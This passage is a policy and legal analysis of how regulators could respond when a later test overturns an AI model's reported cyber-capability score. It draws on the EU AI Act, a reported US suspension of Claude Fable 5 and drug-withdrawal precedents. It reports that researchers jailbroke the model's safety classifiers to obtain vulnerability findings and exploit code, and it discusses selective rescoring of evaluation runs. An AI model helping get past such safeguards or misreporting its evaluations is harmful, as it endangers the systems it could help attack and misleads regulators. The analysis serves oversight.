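The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for such an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a provider is meeting its duties, or it can investigate EU-wide risks from a systemic-risk model, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Before the original M is designated as a systemic-risk model, its developer has only basic duties, such as documentation and copyright compliance, so neither ground fits well. In practice, the Commission would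 have to designate M before it could test M's hacking ability.

Before requesting access to M, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with its developer about internal testing and safeguards, in which the developer could explain how it arrived at 38%. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. To repeat the outside team's test, the AI Office would need to fine-tune M, so ordinary customer access might not be enough.

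The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties for models and the rules on representatives of foreign providers;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

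Only requests for measures to reduce a risk expressly depend on an evaluation. Read literally, the text would let the Commission request a recall with less evidence than it would need to request a filter. A possible defense is that an evaluation can take months and an emergency may require faster action. But EU measures must also be proportionate, and a court would probably expect stronger evidence for a harsher measure. The outside team's 61% result alone would therefore be a weak basis for withdrawing M. It could prompt the AI Office to run its own test, whose result could justify a request.

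Providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, under a recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page. Article 18 requires an authority to state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before acting, although it can act first in urgent cases.

### Binding commitments and refusal

Under Article 93, a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Providers of other models have no such right, so M's developer could use this route only after M is designated. It could then promise to block fine-tuning for hacking tasks, monitor suspicious accounts and retest M every three months with newly published methods. The developer would keep M on sale, and the Commission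 would get enforceable safeguards without having to design them. The weakness is that the developer proposes the measures and knows far more about M than the Commission does.

If the developer refuses a request, the Commission cannot switch M off and can only fine the developer, up to the €60 million maximum. Suppose M brings in €150 million a year in the EU. A developer interested only in money could refuse, pay the maximum fine and keep €90 million of a year's revenue. The Commission might repeat the request and impose another fine, but Article 101 does not mention this, and it contains no daily penalties.

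The Commission has stronger powers over some products built on models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment introduced inspections and periodic penalty payments for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If M's developer runs its own chatbot on M, the Commission could use these powers to enforce the rules for the chatbot, but not to make the developer withdraw M.

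On September 11, 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. By early December, no Article 93 request had become public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States has already forced a developer to take a model offline. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are small AI systems that detect and block potentially dangerous requests.

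Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

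At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

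The order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. 9to5Mac reported that existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new sessions ran on the user's default model or on the older Opus 4.8. Software that called Fable 5 directly also received errors until its owners switched to another model.

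Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department tell a particular company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. An export control expert said the department had never used the 2018 power before, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

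The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. A bill to extend the controls to remote access was still pending in Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that giving access to foreigners inside the United States counts as an export only if it releases technology or source code to them, and that Fable 5's users never see its weights. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, and argued that weights fit the rules best and that some outputs, such as help with cyberattacks, might also count as controlled technology. But the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and does not easily justify a ban on users from every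 other country.

The evidence behind the order is also disputed. Lutnick's letter mentioned the danger from foreign military intelligence, but not cybersecurity. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government makes its own assessments and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required.

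Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but outsiders could repeat its tests. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

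The department lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to listed organizations without a license. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it said, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of significant jailbreaks.

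### How far the Fable 5 case applies to an overturned finding

The dispute did not involve a below-threshold finding. Anthropic had openly described Mythos 5's hacking skills, and Fable 5 had the same skills behind a filter. The Amazon researchers showed that the filter had a gap, but nobody had to revise an estimate of what the model could do. This made the dispute relatively easy to end, because Anthropic could repair the filter and the government could check the repair. M's developer believed M was below the threshold, so it may have no filter to repair. If so, it would have to build one while also arguing about whether the 61% result was right.

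The case shows that the US government can get a hosted model taken offline worldwide in one evening, based on evidence its developer disputes. If a narrow jailbreak was enough, a 23-point jump on a fixed set of hacking tasks might be too. But the case does not establish that such an order is lawful. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with no order to cancel.

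It also offers little guidance on how an authority should weigh a disputed test. Lutnick published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, and Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. M's developer could not tell from this whether 61% is too high or what score would let it resume sales. Article 93 is also vague, but in Europe the developer would at least be told the grounds and, unless the case was urgent, have about two weeks to answer instead of 90 minutes.

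### Open weights

If M's weights are available for download, the developer cannot recall them, because the files work offline and a user can copy them in minutes. Export controls and product recalls usually depend on tracking physical goods, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that software lacks the physical chokepoints that make controls work.

Suppose 30,000 people had downloaded M by May 2026, and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of posting a copy elsewhere after a withdrawal. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. One copy is enough to keep M available, since others can download it and post it again.

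These measures also apply to open models. Systemic-risk models carry extra duties even under an open license, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act's definition of making a model available, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes supplying it free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so the Commission can ask M's developer to take the files down. The definition probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who reposts them for no commercial purpose. In the United States, the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review, so an order like Lutnick's would be weakest against a model that anyone can download.

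The developer can still stop distributing M, and companies that run it for their customers can add filters or switch to another model. The developer can also notify the users it knows about, though many downloads are anonymous. A notice helps defenders most if it describes the kinds of attack M turned out to be good at but leaves out the tuning recipe.

The Commission could also put pressure on websites that host copies. The Digital Services Act can make a hosting service liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. On December 2, 2026, the day the EU's ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images took effect, the Commission used that Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender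 violence pushback* (2026). Nobody in the EU may offer those apps, whereas a request to withdraw M binds only M's developer, and it is untested whether a copy on someone else's page would count as illegal content. Lawmakers could settle this by requiring hosting services to remove a model's weights once the Commission has published a decision to withdraw it.

### Whether withdrawing M would be proportionate

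Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. Withdrawing the hosted M would probably go too far at first, because the 61% result depended on fine-tuning, which the developer can switch off. Once fine-tuning is off, the AI Office could have experts test the service as customers now use it. If they still got more than 50%, perhaps through better prompts, the case for withdrawal would be much stronger.

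Businesses that build products on M have the most to lose from a withdrawal. Some could switch to another model in a day, as many Fable 5 customers had to. Others may have spent months adapting M to their work and would have to do it again with a model that behaves differently. A measure meant to improve security can also leave defenders worse off. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described a loss of cyber capabilities among US allies.

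These businesses also have a right under Article 89 to complain to the AI Office if a model's provider breaks the rules, according to Mondaq. They are well placed to notice problems, but if they complain, they could lose the model they depend on. The Commission could reduce that conflict by giving existing business customers a notice period, say 60 days, while the developer immediately stops accepting new customers and blocks fine-tuning. An attacker who was already a customer would benefit from the delay, so the developer would have to monitor accounts closely during that period.

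Partial restrictions work only if the developer can tell its customers apart, which Anthropic could not do quickly enough. If M's developer had already verified its business customers, it could limit fine-tuning to them instead of ending it for everyone.

### A newer, stronger model still on sale

By May 2026, newer models from other companies might score 75% on the same tasks without any fine-tuning. M's developer would then question what the public gains from withdrawing M, since attackers could use a better model. Anthropic argued similarly about Fable 5 and has proposed judging jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what existing tools can do.

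This argument is serious if attackers can use the newer models in practice. A hosted model that scores 75% but has strong filters and account monitoring may be less useful to a criminal than an open-weight M at 61%, which has no filter and leaves no records with the developer. The Commission should therefore compare what attackers can actually get out of each model, since the raw scores may rank the models in the wrong order.

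If every provider used this argument, each could point to the others, and no model would ever be withdrawn. EU courts do not let a company escape a rule because an authority failed to enforce it against a competitor. If several models pose the same danger, the Commission can request safeguards from all their providers at the same time.

A newer model also reduces the harm of withdrawing M, because M's customers can switch to it. If M's developer sells a stronger, better protected successor, it can move customers to that model and retire M with little disruption. A newer model therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of withdrawing M, and the Commission has to estimate both.

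### Both versions of Model M

The four measures have very different effects on the two versions:

| Measure | Hosted M | Open-weight M |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Apply to every user within days | Apply only where a company runs M for others and adds them |
| Restricted access | Possible if the developer can identify its customers | Affects new downloads only |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends official downloads, but copies keep circulating |
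| Recall | No copies to recall | Impossible in practice |

Suppose again that the outside team published its result on May 1, 2026, and the Commission designated M on October 1. The Commission could not have enforced any request before August 2, when its powers took effect, so any safeguards would have been voluntary for 93 days. After the designation, it could accept binding commitments from the developer of the hosted M and order withdrawal only if the developer refused or a retest still exceeded 50%.

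For the open-weight M, the Commission has less reason to hesitate to ask the developer to stop distribution. Doing so would have little effect on attackers who already have a copy, but it would also do little harm to existing users, who can keep running theirs. It would mainly burden new users and researchers who want to study M. They might turn to altered, unofficial copies, so the developer should publish a digital fingerprint of the original files.

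The developer could have kept the ability to restrict or withdraw M for a year by hosting it before publishing the weights. If outsiders could fine-tune the hosted version, the 61% result would have arrived four months before the planned publication. Without that access, the outside team could not have used its method, and the developer might have published the weights on schedule with the 38% result still on record.

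## Drug approval withdrawal as a precedent

No regulator is known to have withdrawn an AI model because a later test contradicted an earlier one. The FDA has withdrawn drugs for this reason, and since 1992 it has had a faster procedure for withdrawing some of them. In the Menaflex dispute, the agency reversed its decision on a device without a new test. In the drug cases below, a later trial contradicted the evidence behind the approval.

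### Early approval and the trial that must follow

A drug maker normally has to show in well-controlled trials that a drug helps patients before selling it. For some serious diseases, this takes many years. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug sooner, based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumor shrinkage. The maker usually has to run a confirmatory trial afterward to check whether patients live longer or feel better.

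The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* gives four grounds on which the FDA may withdraw an accelerated approval:

- the maker does not carry out the required study with due diligence;
- the study fails to confirm the predicted benefit;
- other evidence demonstrates that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective";
- the maker distributes false or misleading promotional material.

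Under the third ground, the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the evidence leaves open whether the drug works. By contrast, M stays out of the stricter category until the Commission justifies a designation.

The FDA can also withdraw an ordinary approval after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health can suspend the approval first and offer the hearing afterwards, according to the drug act in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938).

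### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for women who had already had a preterm birth (before 37 weeks of pregnancy). FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) describe the evidence for it, a US trial of 463 women. In that trial, 37% of women who received the drug gave birth preterm, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The researchers had not planned to test whether the babies were healthier. A later analysis found death or serious complications in 11.9% of the Makena group and 17.2% of the placebo group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

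The FDA approved Makena on February 3, 2011, on the third attempt, and required a confirmatory trial that measured the babies' health. That trial enrolled 1,708 women and used the same design and entry criteria as the first one, according to *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth*. The confirmatory trial found no benefit. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* gives the rates of early birth as 11% with Makena and 11.5% with placebo, and the rates of illness in newborns as 5.6% and 5.0%. The maker's paper for the FDA put the illness rates at 5.4% and 5.2%, which does not change the conclusion.

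The maker announced the result on March 8, 2019. That October, an FDA advisory panel voted 16–0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, but the FDA's drug center did not propose withdrawal until a year later. The maker asked for a hearing, which took another two years to arrange.

According to Witten's (2023) *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, Covis, which owned Makena by then, accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies. It argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that Makena might still help a high-risk group. Its evidence was an analysis of 87 of the 1,708 women, which Covis called "hypothesis generating". The panel voted 14–1 against keeping Makena on the market during a new trial.

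One panel member pointed out that no study can prove that a drug has no effect, so the evidence was "back to square zero". A later test that overturns an AI finding can be more conclusive. If the outside team's 61% result is sound, M has the ability, and its developer cannot argue that the two tests leave the question open.

FDA (2023) withdrew Makena and eight generic versions as of April 6, 2023, about four years after the failed trial:

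| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result to proposed withdrawal | March 8, 2019 to October 5, 2020 | 577 |
| Proposal to the FDA's agreement to hold a hearing | October 5, 2020 to August 18, 2021 | 317 |
| Agreement to hearing | August 18, 2021 to October 17, 2022 | 425 |
| Hearing to withdrawal | October 17, 2022 to April 6, 2023 | 171 |
| Total | | 1,490 |

Makena's owner had the clearest reason to delay, since it could keep selling the drug until the final order and faced no penalty for contesting the withdrawal and losing. Covis acquired Makena in March 2021, five months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. Others also wanted the drug to stay on the market. No other drug was approved to prevent repeat preterm births, some medical societies still recommended Makena, and several patient groups supported it. Some speakers at the hearing accused others of not disclosing conflicts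 of interest. The FDA also contributed to the delay, since more than a third of it came before the agency proposed withdrawal.

In March 2023 Covis agreed to give up the approval but asked for time to use up its stock and let patients finish treatment, BioPharma Dive reported. The FDA refused. Its drug center wanted a formal order, which would be more certain and would remove the generics at the same time, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*. The FDA acknowledged that some stock was already in circulation, and its announcement did not order a recall.

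The FDA's drug center concluded that it would not have approved Makena in 2011 if it had seen both trials. Even so, the withdrawal took effect in 2023 and did not make earlier sales unlawful. This resembles the Commission's view that M's stricter duties start with the designation. The FDA could withdraw approval without finding anyone at fault. Witten wrote that the decision should rest mainly on the drug's benefits and risks.

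### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act became law on December 29, 2022, too late to apply to Makena. The FDA must now set the conditions of a confirmatory trial, which may include enrollment targets and a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. It may also require the trial to be underway before approval.

Before the reform, the U.S. Code (2013) required the FDA to offer an informal hearing before withdrawing an accelerated approval. Makers now get notice, an explanation, a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal to someone who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. The public can also comment. The FDA has to consult an advisory panel only if the maker asks and no panel has already advised on the issue.

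The FDA first used this procedure against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug from the Swedish company Oncopeptides. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) explains that the agency approved the drug in February 2021 based on results from 97 patients. Ten weeks later, the company submitted the first results of a trial with 495 patients. Pepaxto had not delayed the cancer's progression as planned, and median survival was about five months shorter for patients who took it than for those on the comparison treatment. The estimated increase in the risk of death was not statistically significant.

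Oncopeptides then reassessed 29 patients in the comparison group, contrary to the plan it had agreed with the FDA, and announced that the trial had succeeded. In October 2021 it asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, but changed its mind three months later. The FDA proposed withdrawal on July 7, 2023, and issued the order on February 23, 2024.

The Pepaxto withdrawal took 231 days from proposal to final decision, compared with 913 for Makena. Sutter, Pham and Naran (2024) called it the fastest such withdrawal up to then in *Oncopeptides' Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*. Peter Marks, the official who decided the appeal, credited the clear sequence of steps, according to Pink Sheet's *New accelerated approval withdrawal process more streamlined, Marks says*. But 791 days passed between the trial result and the proposal, compared with 577 for Makena,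 and the reform set no deadline for that stage. Pepaxto is also an easy test of the procedure, because Oncopeptides was no longer selling it in the United States, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA issues final decision to withdraw approval of Pepaxto*.

The FDA rarely has to force a withdrawal. According to *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024), Pepaxto was only the third accelerated approval the agency had withdrawn itself, after Avastin (for breast cancer) in 2011 and Makena. The FDA's power to insist that confirmatory trials start early may matter more. In March 2024 the agency declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was slow enrollment in its confirmatory trials.

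A withdrawal can also cover a single use. On September 30, 2026, the FDA withdrew Zepzelca's approval for patients whose small cell lung cancer had worsened during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown that the drug helped them live longer. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the drug is still approved as a maintenance treatment. Blocking fine-tuning on M while leaving the rest of the service on sale would similarly withdraw one use and keep the others.

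Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels, is closer to misreporting. The FDA proposed withdrawing its approval in April 2026, partly over safety. The agency believes that the original maker's staff chose several patients for rescoring after learning who had received the drug, and did not tell it about the first scores or the rescoring. Amgen, which later bought the maker, argues that the rescoring corrected a few errors and that other evidence supports the drug, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*. An AI developer that rescored only the runs that put its model over a threshold would raise the same suspicion.

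### Comparing drugs with Model M

| Premise | Drugs with accelerated approval | Original Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first decision | The FDA, before sale | The developer |
| Who loses if the evidence is unclear | The maker | The Commission |
| What counts as failure | Endpoints agreed before the confirmatory trial | No agreed score in law; the 50% line is invented |
| Duty to keep testing | Usually a required trial | None before designation |
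| Time needed for a new test | Nearly a decade for Makena | Probably days or weeks |
| Removal | Makers must stop distribution and can collect stock | Works for a hosted model but not for copies of open weights |

The first difference is the hardest to remove. The FDA can end a drug's sales by withdrawing its approval, but M's developer never needed approval to release M. Copying this part of drug law would mean requiring a license before release, which the AI Act does not do. Three other features of drug law could work without a license.

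The first is a duty to retest by a set date. Suppose the law required M's developer to retest M six months after release, using every method that other developers had published by then. The retest would have been due on March 1, 2026, and would have included the tuning method, so the developer would have found the 61% two months before the outside team published it. The authority should choose the methods, as the FDA helped design Makena's confirmatory trial, because the developer could otherwise repeat its weak test and confirm its own mistake. As with the 2022 reform, the law could also require the developer to show before release that it had the staff and computing for the retest.

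Testing a released model is also easier than testing a drug already on sale. Few American women joined Makena's confirmatory trial because they could get the drug from their doctors without risking a placebo, whereas M's release did not make it harder to test.

The second feature is a result, agreed in advance, that triggers a review. The FDA gave little weight to Oncopeptides' change to its analysis because it could point to the original plan. For M, the authority and the developer could agree before release that a score of 50% on the fixed tasks, using any listed method, would trigger a review. They could also agree who would check the tuning data for copies of the tasks. The authority would also need a deadline for opening the review, perhaps 30 days. Drug law has no such deadline, and the FDA took well over a year to act on both Makena and Pepaxto.

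The third is a faster hearing, with a meeting and a written appeal to an official who had no part in the proposal. But even Pepaxto's pace would be slow for a model that can break into computers. A 231-day procedure that began on May 1, 2026, the day the outside team published its result, would end on December 18, 11 weeks after the designation in the earlier examples. AI law would therefore also need an emergency power like the Secretary's, which allows suspension before a hearing, or at least a duty to add interim safeguards.

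When the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, the eight generics that relied on that approval lost theirs too. Likewise, if another developer skipped outside testing because its model was "similarly safe" to M, that decision should be reopened if M's finding is overturned.

Drug law would not carry over well in two respects. First, a maker can collect unsold medicine, and whatever patients keep will run out or expire, but copies of M's weights would remain usable. Second, Covis told the hearing that use of Makena had fallen by 45% since the failed trial, so the news reduced exposure years before the withdrawal, whereas news of M's 61% could attract attackers.

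### Vioxx and the comparison with side effects

Makena may be the wrong comparison because it failed to help, whereas M can do harm that its developer missed. M's ability is more like an undetected side effect. A maker can design a trial to test for the one benefit it promises, but not for every possible harm.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 under an ordinary approval. It ran a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients to find out whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. It was, but the results published in November 2000 showed heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA approved a warning about the finding in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

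The answer came from another trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. Without an FDA order, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, nearly four years after publishing the first warning, and offered refunds for unused pills.

In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticized the article on the first trial for leaving out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Its academic authors replied that these had happened after a cutoff date set in advance. As with M's 38%, a figure can be accurate under the chosen rules and still mislead readers who don't know what those rules exclude.

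Merck could also blame the comparison drug for the difference in heart attacks in the Vioxx case, much as M's developer can blame the outside team's tuning for the 61%. But M's developer already knew that hacking was a danger and had tested for it. A closer parallel would be a drug maker that ran a trial specifically for heart attacks and found no increase because the trial was too short.

The objection is therefore strongest for abilities that nobody thought to test. For these, a scheduled retest on a fixed set of tasks would help as little as another stomach trial would have helped Vioxx patients. The authority would have to rely on incident reports and outside research. The Makena precedent fits better for an ability with its own threshold, like M's, because the developer and the authority know in advance what to measure.

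After Vioxx and other safety scandals, Congress passed a law in 2007 that lets the FDA order a drug's maker to run a new safety study when new information points to a serious risk, even if the agency attached no such condition to the original approval. An equivalent power would suit the original M, which went on sale with no duty to retest. With the power to order a retest within 30 days of a credible outside result, the Commission could have required M's developer to repeat the 61% test by May 31, 2026, four months before the designation.

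## Liability to injured people when the developer had complied

Withdrawing a model or ordering a new test protects people from future harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone the model has already harmed. Suppose in January 2026, four months after M's release, a criminal fine-tuned M with the published method and used it to shut down a hospital's computers. Surgeons had to postpone an operation, and the delay left a patient with a permanent injury. The developer had reported that M was below the threshold and had followed every rule that applied.

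The patient can sue the developer for damages. Ordinary liability law has no compute threshold, so the patient can sue even over the original M, which SB 53 does not cover. No court is known to have decided a claim over a dangerous ability that a developer had reported as absent. The closest precedents concern asbestos, medical devices, drugs and pesticides.

### Compliance as evidence in American courts

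An injured person in the United States can usually claim negligence, which means that the company failed to take reasonable care, or strict product liability, which depends more on the product's safety than on the company's conduct. The basic rule is that a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. The Congressional Research Service (2014) quotes this rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow the Restatement but do not have to.

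Under Section 4 of the Restatement, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. Obeying the rule counts in the company's favor, but a jury can still find the product defective, because safety rules usually set a minimum and a careful company may have to do more. Compliance helps more if the rule is recent and deals with the exact danger that caused the injury. It helps M's developer little, because no rule required the company to test M for hacking ability.

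Some courts do not let the jury hear about compliance. In a case about a scaffold, Mundy (2023) concluded in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's lead opinion that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in strict product liability cases. In Pennsylvania, M's developer could probably use its compliance only against a negligence claim.

Breaking a safety law normally proves negligence, but the American Law Institute's Restatement on physical harm excuses a party that neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the law apply. If a state law imposed duties based on a model's hacking ability, a developer whose sound test had missed that ability could claim the excuse after later testing found it, but a developer that had tested carelessly could not, because it should have known about the ability.

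### The duty to test and to know the field

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed two lung diseases. The insulation makers argued that they could not have known the danger to workers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against them. The court held that a manufacturer has the duties of an expert in its field, so it must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products as thoroughly as their dangers warrant. None of the makers had tested how their products affected workers.

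Under this standard, M's developer could not defend itself by claiming that nobody on its staff had read the other developer's publication. An expert in capability testing would have known about the tuning method, and trying it would have cost little. If someone had invented the method only after the attack, M's developer could rely on *Borel*, since no expert could have known about it.

The patient would also face the obstacle that a model used over the internet may not count as a product. The Restatement defines a product mainly as "tangible personal property" (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*), and such a model is not tangible. Courts have started to allow product liability claims despite this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used a chatbot app, a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed where they concerned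 the app's design and not the ideas expressed in the conversations.

The criminal's role is a harder problem. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the makers were remote from the shooters. The developer of an open-weight M could make the same argument. A developer that hosts M is less remote, because it had the criminal as a customer and could have blocked the fine-tuning.

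The patient must also prove that careful testing would have prevented the injury. Suppose that if the developer had measured 61%, it would have added safeguards that stop 40% of such attacks. The patient would probably lose a negligence case, because the attack would more likely than not have succeeded anyway.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law wouldn't help this patient much, because a human directed the attack, and the developer could still dispute causation and foreseeability.

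### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Injured people mostly sue under state law, and federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Because of this effect, called preemption, a federal approval can be a complete defense.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had reviewed the device through premarket approval, its most demanding process, which took the agency about 1,200 hours per application on average. Congress had barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the maker would impose such a requirement, so the patient's claims failed. Patients can still sue over a breach of the federal requirements if state law provides a matching claim. The Court had already held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the quicker clearance Menaflex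 later received does not generally block lawsuits.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way that the FDA-approved label did not forbid. Congress had not expressly barred state lawsuits over prescription drugs, and FDA rules let the maker strengthen its warning without waiting for approval. The Court upheld her verdict against the maker because it could have obeyed both federal and state law, and because it was responsible for the label at all times.

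The Supreme Court extended the reasoning in *Riegel* in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for years, developed cancer and won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. As Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars state failure-to-warn claims when the Environmental Protection Agency has registered the product and approved its label without that warning. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products covered by similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

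*Durnell* is the most relevant of these cases to an overturned finding, because the parties disagreed about whether the agency had judged the danger correctly. The jury's contrary view could not prevail while the agency's approval stood. If Congress passed an AI law with a similar clause, and a federal agency accepted M's 38% result under that law, the patient might be unable to argue that the developer should have warned of M's real ability, even with the 61% result as evidence. The patient would have to wait for the agency to reverse its decision, which took the FDA four years after Makena's failed trial.

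No federal agency approves AI models before their release, so M's developer has no such approval to rely on. Its position is much closer to that of the drug maker in *Wyeth*, since it wrote the report on M and could have corrected it at any time.

### Approvals obtained by deception

A rule that protects approved products gives a company a reason to mislead the agency that approves them. *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws that the FDA had refused to clear for the spine. The maker and its consultant then got the same parts cleared for arm and leg bones, and surgeons used them in the spine. Injured patients argued that the FDA had cleared the screws only because the two companies lied about what the screws were for.

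The Supreme Court rejected the claim because punishing fraud on the FDA is the agency's job, and the agency has its own powers to do so. The Court also worried that applicants who feared such lawsuits would submit far more documents than the FDA wanted. Patients can still bring ordinary claims over a dangerous product unless the product's approval blocks them, but they cannot sue over the deception of the agency.

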